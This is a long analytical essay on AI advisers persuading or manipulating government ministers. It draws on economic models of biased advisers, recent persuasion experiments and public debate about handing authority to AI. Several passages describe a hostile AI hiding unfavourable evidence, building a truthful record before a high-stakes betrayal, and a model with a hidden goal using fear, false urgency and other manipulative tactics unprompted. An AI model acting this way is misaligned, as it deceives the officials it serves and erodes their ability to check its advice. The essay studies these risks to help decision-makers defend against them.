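The same commenter compared AI advisers to human technical advisers, whose biases have not destroyed democracies, and with low confidence expected AI persuasion to cause problems of roughly the same size. The commenter thought this would change if decision-makers had to defer to AI on a massive scale. They would have to do so if they could no longer understand the issues at all, even with help from advisers who argue against each other, and if the simple default actions had become catastrophic.

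Advice that a leader can't follow is more dangerous when she also can't safely reject it. A minister who can't follow a plan to reorganise surgery can turn it down and keep the present system. Patients will go on waiting, but she can take another month and ask for a plan she understands. A rival adviser may need only to point out a flaw she can grasp, such as a contract with no exit clause. Now suppose an AI reports that a cyberattack will disable every hospital within the hour, and offers a defence that no engineer could check in a day. A rival AI says the defence is a trap. Even if neither system is especially persuasive, the minister is in serious trouble, because she can't tell which is right and doing nothing may be the worst choice.

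Leaders could lose track of events in this way if AI progress became fast enough. At the hundredfold speed-up that Rushing had in mind, a year's worth of research would take less than four days, and a cabinet that met weekly would have almost two years of developments to catch up on each time. Some would not matter to the cabinet, but ministers would need help identifying the ones that did, and the AI would be the obvious source of that help.

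The commenter asked Rushing what catastrophic thing an AI could convince people of that human advisers could not. Rushing had no specific guess beyond the series of odd decisions in his essay, and said the AI might not need to be especially persuasive.

The commenter then objected to the word "persuasion", arguing that if leaders defer on every strategic question because the AI is so competent, the task is to make trustworthy advisers, and a title about persuasive AI draws attention to the wrong thing. Their views were now close, and the commenter said the two had partly been picturing different systems. In terms of the fictional systems in *AI 2027*, the commenter was usually thinking of those between Agent-3 and Agent-4, while Rushing was describing the more capable range from Agent-4 to Agent-5. The commenter agreed that the temptation to defer to systems in that higher range would probably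 be great.

The choice of word affects which safeguards a government adopts. A government worried about persuasion might teach ministers to recognise anchoring and flattery, or test models for manipulative language. Neither would help a minister about to approve a plainly written plan that nobody in her department understands. She needs some reason to trust the system that wrote it, such as evidence about how it behaves when it could gain by misleading her.

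Still, the sceptics' distinction is less clear than it sounds, because an AI adviser can manipulate a person into deferring to it. It can exaggerate the urgency of a decision, make a rival adviser look unreliable, or write needlessly complicated plans. A minister may then think a plan is beyond her understanding when she could have followed it if the AI had explained more.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a range of ways to treat an AI. At one end, people assume that it is plotting against them and use it only under safeguards meant to work even if it is. At the other end, full deference, they trust the AI without such safeguards and would be in trouble if it were badly misaligned. The post assumes that someone has dealt separately with several of the worst problems, including tampered training data and systems that behave differently when they know they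 are being tested. Deferring is still risky, because a well-meaning adviser can be wrong. This is especially worrying in moral philosophy, where there is no agreed way to check an answer and a brilliant but mistaken argument could convince almost everyone.

### Why deferring can be sensible

A leader may defer to an AI simply because it is right more often. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). Metaculus also compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). The gap was about as small in spring 2026, but it had been 20 points in spring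 2025.

Most ministers are not professional forecasters, so they may gain more from deferring than the tie suggests. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and the minister on 70%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34% of the questions, and the AI will be right in 79% of those disagreements. If she always defers, she will be right 90% of the time instead of 70%. She can beat 90% only if she can tell which disagreements she is right about. This gets harder as the AI improves. If it were right 99% of the time, she would be right in only about one disagreement in 43.

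But the questions in these contests have answers that arrive fairly soon and are clear enough to score. That is true of a forecast that waiting times will fall by fifteen weeks, but whether surgeons should have to justify themselves in writing when they overrule a computer depends on how much the minister values their independence. She could sensibly defer to the AI on the forecast and make the other decision herself. The calculation also assumes that the AI's mistakes are honest. If it were wrong mainly when a false answer served its own aims, she could be much worse off deferring to it, even at 90% accuracy.

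People do let chatbots make judgements that depend on the user's own values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort users' picture of reality or lead them to judge or act in ways that did not reflect their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though they were more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. In some, Claude passed firm moral judgement on people it knew only from the user's account. In others, it wrote entire personal messages, which users seemed to send word for word.

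Sceptics can reasonably point to the low rate. The researchers also measured the potential for harm, not proven harm, and studied ordinary consumers, not leaders with staff. It is harder to dismiss the findings that conversations with this potential became more common over time and that users rated them more highly than others. If developers train on such ratings, they could encourage deference without meaning to.

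### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about how much people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, for Axios, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their reasoning resembles the minister's arithmetic. They think that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing it control becomes irrational, or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should logically prefer once statistics show they are safer than human drivers.

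The comparison works better for driving than for government. Every trip gives feedback, a company can count accidents over millions of miles, and nearly everyone agrees on what a car should do. A country can try a foreign policy only once, and its citizens may not agree afterwards on whether it worked.

Mills linked this outlook to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a February interview with *The New York Times*, Amodei said that people would want to hand AI the decisions that lives and safety depend on, though society would need time to adapt. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often spoken in favour of human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

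Other executives had already rejected a handover, though they did not name Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said earlier that month that he wanted people to have agency over the future. He called losing all control in exchange for curing cancer "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

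Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, and that only some of them thought it would be good. Elon Musk repeated his prediction that superintelligence would leave humans "like pet Labradors". Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, cited Genesis and said God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

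Amodei replied the day the report appeared, in a post that NDTV Profit reprints in *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have always claimed it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, but that even if they were right, efficiency would not justify giving up legitimacy and self-determination. He thought the same argument applied "word for word" to government by AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Axios stood by its report.

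Amodei thought the report had confused government by AI with the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He expected automation to save many lives but thought it might need to slow down where it threatened jobs. He didn't think other AI companies differed much from his own on this. He wrote that some of their chief executives repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

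The minister's roadmap falls between handing government to an AI and handing it a task. She still signs every decision, but the AI may have done all the work of deciding what she should sign. Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. In September Altman had warned the United Nations Security Council about systems that "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". Amodei's post came closest to this problem in discussing AI that builds its own successors. He wrote that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to do this without meaningful human supervision or understanding, and that "we may want limits". The Straits Times pointed out that he did not say where those limits should be.

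## How far a biased adviser can move a careful listener

People who believe AI advice could manipulate leaders disagree with sceptics about how well people check advice. Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem since the early 1980s. In their models, an adviser knows more than the decision-maker and wants something different, and the decision-maker never makes a mistake in reasoning. Real ministers do make such mistakes, but the models are useful because they separate two dangers. The first is the influence an adviser can have even over a perfect reasoner, which teaching ministers to spot biases won't stop. The second is any further influence, which has to come from the listener's errors or from something she doesn't know.

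### An honest investigation with a purpose

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. The judge at first thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and she convicts if the evidence raises that to at least 50%. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full results. The judge knows how he designed the investigation, and why.

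The prosecutor can still gain from this. If 30 of 100 such defendants are guilty, the judge acquits all 100 without an investigation and convicts only the 30 after a perfect one. The prosecutor's best investigation implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge works out that half of these 60 are guilty, which just meets her standard, so she convicts them all. She acquits the other 40, who are all innocent.

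He can't do better. A rational person can't expect evidence to make her more confident on average, because if she did, she should already be more confident. So the judge's beliefs after the investigation have to average 30%. They do, because she is at 50% in 60 cases and at zero in 40, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If x is the share of defendants she convicts, her belief must be at least 0.5 in each of those cases and can't be below zero in the rest. So 0.5x can't exceed 0.3, and x can't exceed 0.6.

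Only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation, because the judge is right exactly as often as before. She was right about the 70 innocent defendants without it, and is right about 30 guilty and 40 innocent ones with it. She now wrongly convicts 30 innocent defendants instead of wrongly acquitting 30 guilty ones. The model treats both errors as equally bad for her, even though wrongful convictions send innocent people to prison.

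An AI adviser has similar freedom when a minister asks it to investigate something. It can choose which hospitals and years to compare, and whether to measure the average wait or the longest one. Even if every figure is correct and she knows that the system favours the plan, the adviser might still get her approval twice as often as a full investigation would.

But the same arithmetic limits the adviser. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating with a rational listener would serve the prosecutor better than designing the investigation. If a listener starts with belief p and acts only at belief t or above, an adviser can get her to act in at most p/t of cases. The politician whose AI accused his aide started with a 5% belief that the aide was disloyal and needed 90% to justify a dismissal. A careful politician in his position would dismiss the aide in at most 5.6% of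 cases, and at least nine in ten of the aides he dismissed would be disloyal. The AI in that story does far better because the politician doesn't know that all his sources trace back to one system.

The limit is much looser when the listener is already nearly convinced. A minister who gives each plan a 45% chance of being worthwhile, and needs 50% to approve it, could end up approving 90% of such plans. An adviser that also chooses which plans to raise would look for ones like these.

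Yes-or-no decisions suit this kind of persuasion best. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist commissions a study for a politician who can set a policy anywhere on a scale and adjusts it smoothly as her beliefs change. The lobbyist does best with either a fully revealing study or none at all, depending on how much his preferred policy varies with the facts, so he gains nothing from a slanted one. Industry-funded studies do often favour the industry, and Kamenica and Gentzkow suspect this is because the audience isn't fully rational, the funders can distort the results afterwards, or real preferences differ from those in the example.

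The judge can also protect herself with information of her own. She is exactly undecided when she convicts, so even a little more evidence would help her. If she has a test that is right 80% of the time, and the prosecutor doesn't know about it, she can use it on the 60 people his investigation implicates. She then judges 48 of those 60 correctly, and 88 of all 100 defendants.

If he does know about her test, he will redesign the investigation. His best design leaves most defendants at a 20% chance of guilt, where her test decides the verdict, and a few at 80%, where she convicts whatever the test shows. This gets him about 43 convictions. Her test alone would have produced 38, so the investigation gains him only 5, compared with the 60 it gained him when she had no test. Her test has therefore taken away nearly all of his influence. His investigation still doesn't help her, because she is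 right 80 times in 100, the same as with her test alone.

All of this assumes that the judge understands the investigation. Suppose she wrongly thinks it reveals everything, so she treats any result pointing to guilt as proof. Under the original design, she still convicts 60 people and is still right in 70 of the 100 cases, so her mistake only makes her overconfident. But the prosecutor no longer needs results that really make guilt at least 50% likely, and can order tests that implicate everybody. She then convicts all 100 defendants and is right about 30 of them, far fewer than if she had ignored him.

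Her beliefs now average 100% when they should average 30%. A judge who knew how common guilt was could notice this after enough trials, but a minister rarely makes the same decision often enough to do so. In a survey of the field, Kamenica (2019) explicitly limits the theory to people who understand how the information was generated and respond to it rationally.

### Advice that costs nothing to give

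Often a minister has no study to look at, only the adviser's word. Economists call this cheap talk, because a false statement is as easy for the adviser to make as a true one. In a simple example, the minister has to decide what share of operations to send to private clinics. The adviser knows the best share, but to her every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely to be the best. She wants to choose the best share, while the adviser wants one ten percentage points higher. For each of them, the loss grows with the square of the distance between the share she chooses and the share they want.

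If the minister believed every figure, the adviser would add ten points to the truth. Knowing this, she would subtract ten, so the adviser would add twenty, and so on until exact figures meant nothing. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such an adviser can credibly convey only the range in which the truth lies.

In the simplest case, the adviser says either "low" or "high", depending on which side of a dividing line x the truth falls on a scale from 0 to 1. The minister chooses the middle of the range the message indicates, which is x/2 for "low" and (1 + x)/2 for "high". If the truth is exactly x, the best choice for an adviser with bias b is x + b. The minister's two possible choices must then be equally good for the adviser, or it would gain by moving the line. So x + b must lie halfway between them, which gives x + b = (1 + 2x)/4 and therefore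 x = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the line falls at 30%. She chooses 15% if the adviser tells her that the best share is below the line, and 65% if the adviser tells her that it is above. If the best share is exactly 30%, the adviser wants 40%, which is 25 points from either choice.

A smaller bias allows more messages. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) works through the general case, in which each range has to be 4b longer than the one below it. With N ranges, these extra lengths add up to 2N(N − 1)b, which must be less than 1, the length of the scale. For b = 0.1, two ranges give 0.4 and three give 1.2, so she can get at most two. A bias of one percentage point (b = 0.01) allows seven. Once b reaches 1/4, even two ranges won't fit, so the adviser's words convey nothing and she chooses 50% whatever it tells her.

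In this example, the minister would do better to believe the adviser than to treat the advice with careful suspicion. Without advice, her typical error (the square root of her average squared error) is 29 points. With the two messages it falls to 18, but if she had simply believed the adviser, she would never have been more than ten points out. Believing the adviser is also better than ignoring the advice until the bias reaches about 33 points. So a minister might sensibly defer to a biased system if she knows that the bias is slight. If the bias were 60 points, believing the adviser would typically leave her 46 points out, much worse than if she had never asked.

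The listener's suspicion hurts the adviser too. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) shows that both sides in this model prefer the more informative version. An adviser with good intentions therefore has a reason to make its aims easy to verify.

Even a strongly biased adviser may be believable on some questions. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and wants the customer to buy one, but doesn't care which. The customer can't rely on the seller's praise, but can believe him about which product is better, since he gains nothing by lying about that. His advice raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and both of them benefit. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to make the health service depend on a shared scheduling platform might give a minister honest advice on which supplier to use, as long as it has no favourite supplier, but the minister still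 couldn't rely on its advice about whether to use a shared platform at all.

Chung and Harbaugh tested people's behaviour against a cheap-talk model and concluded that openness about an expert's incentives can improve communication but doesn't necessarily make the advice unbiased.

### Evidence that an adviser can hide

In a third kind of model, the adviser can hide evidence but can't fake it. Milgrom (1981) found in *Good News and Bad News* that a suspicious buyer can then get a salesman to reveal everything. Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument at about the same time.

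Suppose suppliers of scheduling software have safety audit scores from 1 to 10, all equally common, and each supplier can publish its score or withhold it. If a minister assumed that silent suppliers had the average score of 5.5, every supplier with a 6 or better would publish. The silent ones would then average 3, so those with a 4 or 5 would publish too. The rest would average 2, so those with a 3 would publish, and then those with a 2. Only suppliers with a 1 would stay silent, so the minister would learn every score without compelling anyone to publish.

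This fails if she can't tell whether a supplier has anything to hide. If half the suppliers were never audited, and are no better or worse than the rest, a silent supplier may have no score to report. Suppliers with scores of 1 to 4 then benefit from staying silent, because she will rate a silent supplier at about 4.6. Milgrom acknowledges that his main result assumes the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". A minister can't verify such a statement from an AI that has read thousands of documents on hospitals.

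Suppose an AI briefs a minister on whether pooling waiting lists works, and ten studies exist, five favourable and five unfavourable. Each favourable result is twice as likely if pooling works as if it doesn't, and each unfavourable result is half as likely. If she starts at even odds and reads all ten, she doubles the odds five times and halves them five times, so she ends at even odds. If the AI shows her only four favourable studies, all accurately reported, and she believes they are the only ones, correct reasoning leads her to odds of 16 to 1, or 94% confidence that pooling works.

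If she knew that ten studies existed, she could assume, like Milgrom's sceptic, that all six missing ones were unfavourable. Her confidence would then drop to 20%, and the AI would do better by showing her all ten.

But a minister may only have time for four studies. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in a limited number of facts, and finds that the salesman will pick the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If the AI picked four favourable studies from ten, the minister should be about 69% confident that pooling works, because ten studies would include at least four favourable ones 98% of the time if it works and 44% of the time if it doesn't. If the AI picked them from a hundred, she should stay at 50%, because a hundred studies would almost certainly include four favourable ones either way.

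The same page of evidence can therefore justify 94%, 69% or 50%, depending on how many studies the AI had to choose from. A human aide who found four studies in an afternoon may have shown the minister all of them. An AI that can search the whole literature in minutes has far more to choose from, so its four best examples are weaker evidence unless it also reports how many studies it found.

### A good record on small matters

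If the minister can't check the evidence, she may rely on the adviser's record. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies people who have to decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. An adviser earns credibility by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. In some situations the adviser then benefits from exploiting that reputation.

Suppose the minister thinks there is a 10% chance that her AI is hostile. A friendly AI always tells her the truth. A hostile one could gain 1 by lying about a small matter, but she would find out and stop using it. If it expects a later decision where a lie would gain it 50, it will tell the truth for now, provided it has more than a 2% chance of still being her adviser when that decision comes. After a hundred accurate answers, she should still think there is a 10% chance that it is hostile, because a hostile AI would have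 given the same answers.

Her record of its answers would be much better evidence if hostile systems lied early about small matters instead of waiting for an important one. If a hostile AI lied about one small matter in ten, it would almost never answer a hundred such questions without lying, and a clean record would leave about a three-in-a-million chance that it was hostile. So the value of a track record depends on how a hostile adviser would have behaved over the same period, and she can't learn that from the record. Experiments can show whether people allow for this when they judge an adviser.

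It may still be reasonable for her to use the AI. Sobel's theory also explains why long relationships can work without binding contracts. If a hundred good answers each gained her 1 and the betrayal lost her 50, she would come out ahead even with a hostile adviser. She would not if the betrayal lost her 1,000, or if it left her unable to replace the system. She can improve her position by limiting how much any single decision depends on the AI's word. A hostile AI then has less to gain by waiting, so it has to betray her early, when the damage is small, or continue to be useful.

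### Advisers who disagree

A second adviser with different aims might also protect the listener. In later work on competition between persuaders, Gentzkow and Kamenica note that many people have expected competition to bring out more information, and that this belief lies behind press freedom and courts where two sides argue. The prosecutor's case shows how competition could do this.

If the defence can commission its own investigations, with access to everything the prosecutor can examine, one side always gains from a further inquiry until the judge knows the truth. When she puts the probability of guilt above zero but below 50%, the prosecutor gains from an inquiry that might raise it to at least 50%. When she puts it at 50% or more but is not yet certain, the defence gains from one that might lower it below 50%. She ends up convicting the 30 guilty defendants and acquitting the other 70,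 although neither lawyer was trying to inform her.

Competition also helps with the ten studies. If one AI wants her to approve pooling and another wants her to reject it, the first shows her the five favourable studies and the second the five unfavourable ones. She ends at even odds, even though she didn't know how many studies there were. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition between advisers works. A sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need it, because she can get all the information from one adviser by being sceptical. If she is unsophisticated or badly informed, competition isn't generally enough, though it can be if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

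Gentzkow and Kamenica take a simple condition for full disclosure from Milgrom and Roberts. Whatever the truth is, at least one adviser must want it known. Two AIs could argue fiercely about cost and still not meet this condition. If pooling would close small rural wards, and neither AI's aims depend on those wards, neither has a reason to mention the closures.

Two AIs that appear to be rivals may want the same outcome. If both want pooling approved, the second may add the fifth favourable study and leave out all the unfavourable ones, which raises the minister's confidence from 94% to 97%. The correct figure is still 50%, so the second opinion has made her worse informed.

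Checking advisers against each other takes more care when they offer only opinions. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) finds that a decision-maker who consults a single biased expert misses a substantial amount of what the expert knows. Wolitzky describes a way to get the truth from two such experts. The decision-maker follows their advice if they agree and does something they both dislike if they differ, so neither gains by being the only one to lie.

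Punishing advisers when they disagree offers no protection if they tell the same lie, which two copies of one model could do without communicating. It also punishes honest disagreement. Lu (2017) found that a decision-maker can't count on learning the whole truth once she has to allow for some error in what the advisers observe. Lu's results favour consulting advisers with small and opposite biases. Two systems from the same developer may well have small biases, but these probably run in the same direction.

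### What a sceptic has to know

Distrusting AI in general would not have protected anyone in these examples. The minister needs to know how the adviser chose what to show her, roughly how much it left out, and in which direction and how strongly it is biased. If she relies on its track record, she also needs some idea of how a hostile system would have behaved over the same period.

Suppose the minister thinks her plan has a 60% chance of working, and a flattering chatbot agrees with her 95% of the time when she is right and 80% of the time when she is wrong. If she knows these rates, its agreement should raise her confidence only to 64%. Its disagreement is much more informative and should lower her confidence to 27%. If she mistakenly thinks it agrees with just 20% of her mistakes, its agreement will raise her confidence to 88%. A minister who distrusted everything chatbots told her would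 ignore its disagreement as well as its praise.

The mathematics also assumes that the listener has thought of the relevant possibility. The judge, for example, knows that a defendant is either guilty or innocent. In the forum post *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist who applied the model to persuasive AI expected that in most cases nobody could in practice list all the possible states of the world. The minister who approved the scheduling platform had no belief about what it would cost to leave, because nobody had raised the question, so an adviser would have had no scepticism to overcome on that point.

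Governments could supply some of the missing knowledge through procedure. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to medical trials, which researchers have to register before enrolling patients, so that readers can see if the researchers later depart from the plan. A minister could likewise ask an AI to state which studies it will look for, and how it will weigh them, before it starts. But researchers who register a trial don't yet know how it will turn out, while a language model may have learned the findings of published studies during its training, and could propose whichever search rule favours the answer it is biased towards. It would be safer for the minister's officials to write the rule themselves, or to have a system with different aims write it.

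## How persuasive AI systems are now, and whether they try to manipulate

Economic theory can show how far an adviser could move a listener who reasons perfectly, but measuring how far AI systems move real people takes experiments. The two largest sets of experiments come from overlapping teams at the University of Oxford, other universities and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. In both, people rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points means that the conversation moved people 10 points along the scale on average.

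### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations between 76,977 British adults and 19 language models about 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. One of the most persuasive models, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted people's views by almost 12 points. Reading only a 200-word message from an AI shifted them by 6 or 7 points.

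Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model answers, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were about the same size but had different post-training were 3.5 points apart.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to build a second model that predicted how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least twelve replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of open models by 2.3 points, from 7.3, and made a small open model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points, from 9.8, perhaps because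 their replies were too alike for the choice to matter much. Barnes had imagined a developer paying for 30 million conversations to train a persuader. Far fewer seem to be enough to improve a weak model, but a strong one may gain little from this method.

Personal information made the models surprisingly little more persuasive. Some models were given a participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some had also been trained on facts such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average, and no version of it added more than 1 point. This is evidence against the idea that an AI adviser could easily find the one argument that works on a particular minister. But an adviser that had processed a year of her edits would have much more information about her than the paragraph and few facts used here.

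Instructing models to supply facts and evidence helped most, making them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade. Two well-known psychological techniques did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

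Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. About 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but instructing the March version of GPT-4o to supply facts cut its accuracy from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a system combining all the methods that increased persuasion would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

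But the false claims don't seem to be what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce many facts gets more of them wrong. If so, a briefing would keep most of its persuasive force even after a minister's officials struck out every false sentence.

### AI against champion debaters

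*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, which the 2025 experiments had not done. The study ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, using models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the policies everyone would argue about.

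| Persuaders | Preparation | Average effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
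| The same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have said | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Even the most persuasive person in the first two experiments, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with between 24% and 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

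People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, so the researchers also tested whether AI could persuade them to donate money. They recruited canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children and gave each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a canvasser increased donations by about 7p a person, and talking to the AI increased them by about 21p. The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The sums are small, but the result shows that the AI's advantage isn't limited to changing what people say they believe.

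### Where the advantage comes from

An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. In one version of the experiment, the researchers made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write roughly as much as the debaters did. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

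The restrictions cut the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants also rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only about 7 points lower for how well they felt it understood them. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

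In these conversations, AI won mainly by saying more. That gives little support to the fear that AI already knows hidden flaws in people's reasoning, and fits better with the worry about selective evidence. People also weren't good at spotting false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had "lied or made things up".

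The experiment doesn't settle whether length or speed mattered more, since the researchers restricted both at once. It also handicapped the humans in ways a government office would not. They couldn't paste in text or type while the other person was writing, whereas a minister's aide can spend a week on a memo and include as many facts as she has time to read. If the minister limits everyone to a single page, the AI faces a restriction similar to the one that produced the tie.

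If a minister limited an AI adviser to one page, it would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and few ministers have someone like that on staff. The limit would also give the AI an excuse to present a short, one-sided selection of evidence.

### Why an earlier review found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and seemed to show that AI had no advantage over people in persuasion. AI's average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing, and the true average could plausibly have been slightly below zero.

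The review's search ended in May 2025, and the models in it ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Seven of its twelve comparisons used a single written message, so the AI could not answer objections or add facts over several turns. The results also varied far more between studies than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular use of AI. When the reviewers considered model, subject and format together, AI did much better in conversations than in single messages. They warned against relying on this finding because they had fitted five factors to only twelve results.

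I think the review fairly describes what AI could do before mid-2025, mostly in formats that didn't suit AI. It gives little reason to doubt the newer experiments, which were larger and compared humans and AI under the same conditions.

### How much further it could go

If superhuman persuasion means changing minds more reliably than the best human persuaders, AI has already achieved it in short text conversations with strangers. AI's effect was 13.9 points, about 1.4 times that of the best individual human.

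Adding more facts can't raise persuasion much further unless people are willing to read for longer. Persuasion rose by 4.2 points when the number of claims went from about 12 to 37. Because it rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, another 4.2 points would take roughly another tripling, to about 114. The AI was already writing about 1,900 words in a typical conversation, which lasted 14 minutes. Three times as many words would take about 25 minutes just to read.

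A more capable AI might instead choose better facts. It might also have information that nobody else in the conversation has, which could matter a great deal to a minister facing an unfamiliar technology. The experiments finished in May 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. The 2025 results implied that a hundred times more computing power would add only about 3 points, but that forecast did not account for new training methods, which had mattered more than model size.

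The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the newer experiments again in September 2026, typically ten months after they had discussed a policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers offered its participants a new £1 and could no longer detect any effect of the AI or human persuaders.

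This is reassuring about decisions that people can revisit, but less so about a minister who signs a contract the same afternoon, because the contract stays in force after her enthusiasm has gone. In the waiting-list plan, the adviser needed her agreement only a few times.

### Manipulative tactics, with and without instructions

In all these experiments, the researchers told the AI to persuade, but they didn't set out to test whether it would use unfair means without being asked to. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants made choices about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some read cards that favoured one side, while others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards a particular choice.

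In one version, the model also had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, it had the hidden goal and a warning not to invent facts or deceive anyone. A separate AI system then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, social pressure and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal.

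The lower figure, 8.8% of replies, matters more for advice to leaders because it suggests that having a goal can be enough to make a model use some manipulation. Each participant had at least five exchanges with the model. If manipulative tactics appeared independently in 8.8% of replies, about 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. The tactics probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true share may be lower. The 8.8% figure also isn't the rate in ordinary use, where an AI shouldn't have a goal that it conceals from the user.

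Using more tactics didn't reliably bring more success. On public policy, both versions of the model generally influenced people more than the cards did, but the manipulative version did no better than the other, despite using tactics in over three times as many replies. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening opinions that people already held, but not at reversing them or at getting people to invest their bonus. On health, it reversed more opinions than the other version did, and the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening them. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures.

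People were less likely to be persuaded when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged other people or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings. People may recognise scare tactics and resist them, or the model may have appealed to fear only in conversations where milder arguments had already failed. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations, and they checked enough correlations that a few may be due to chance.

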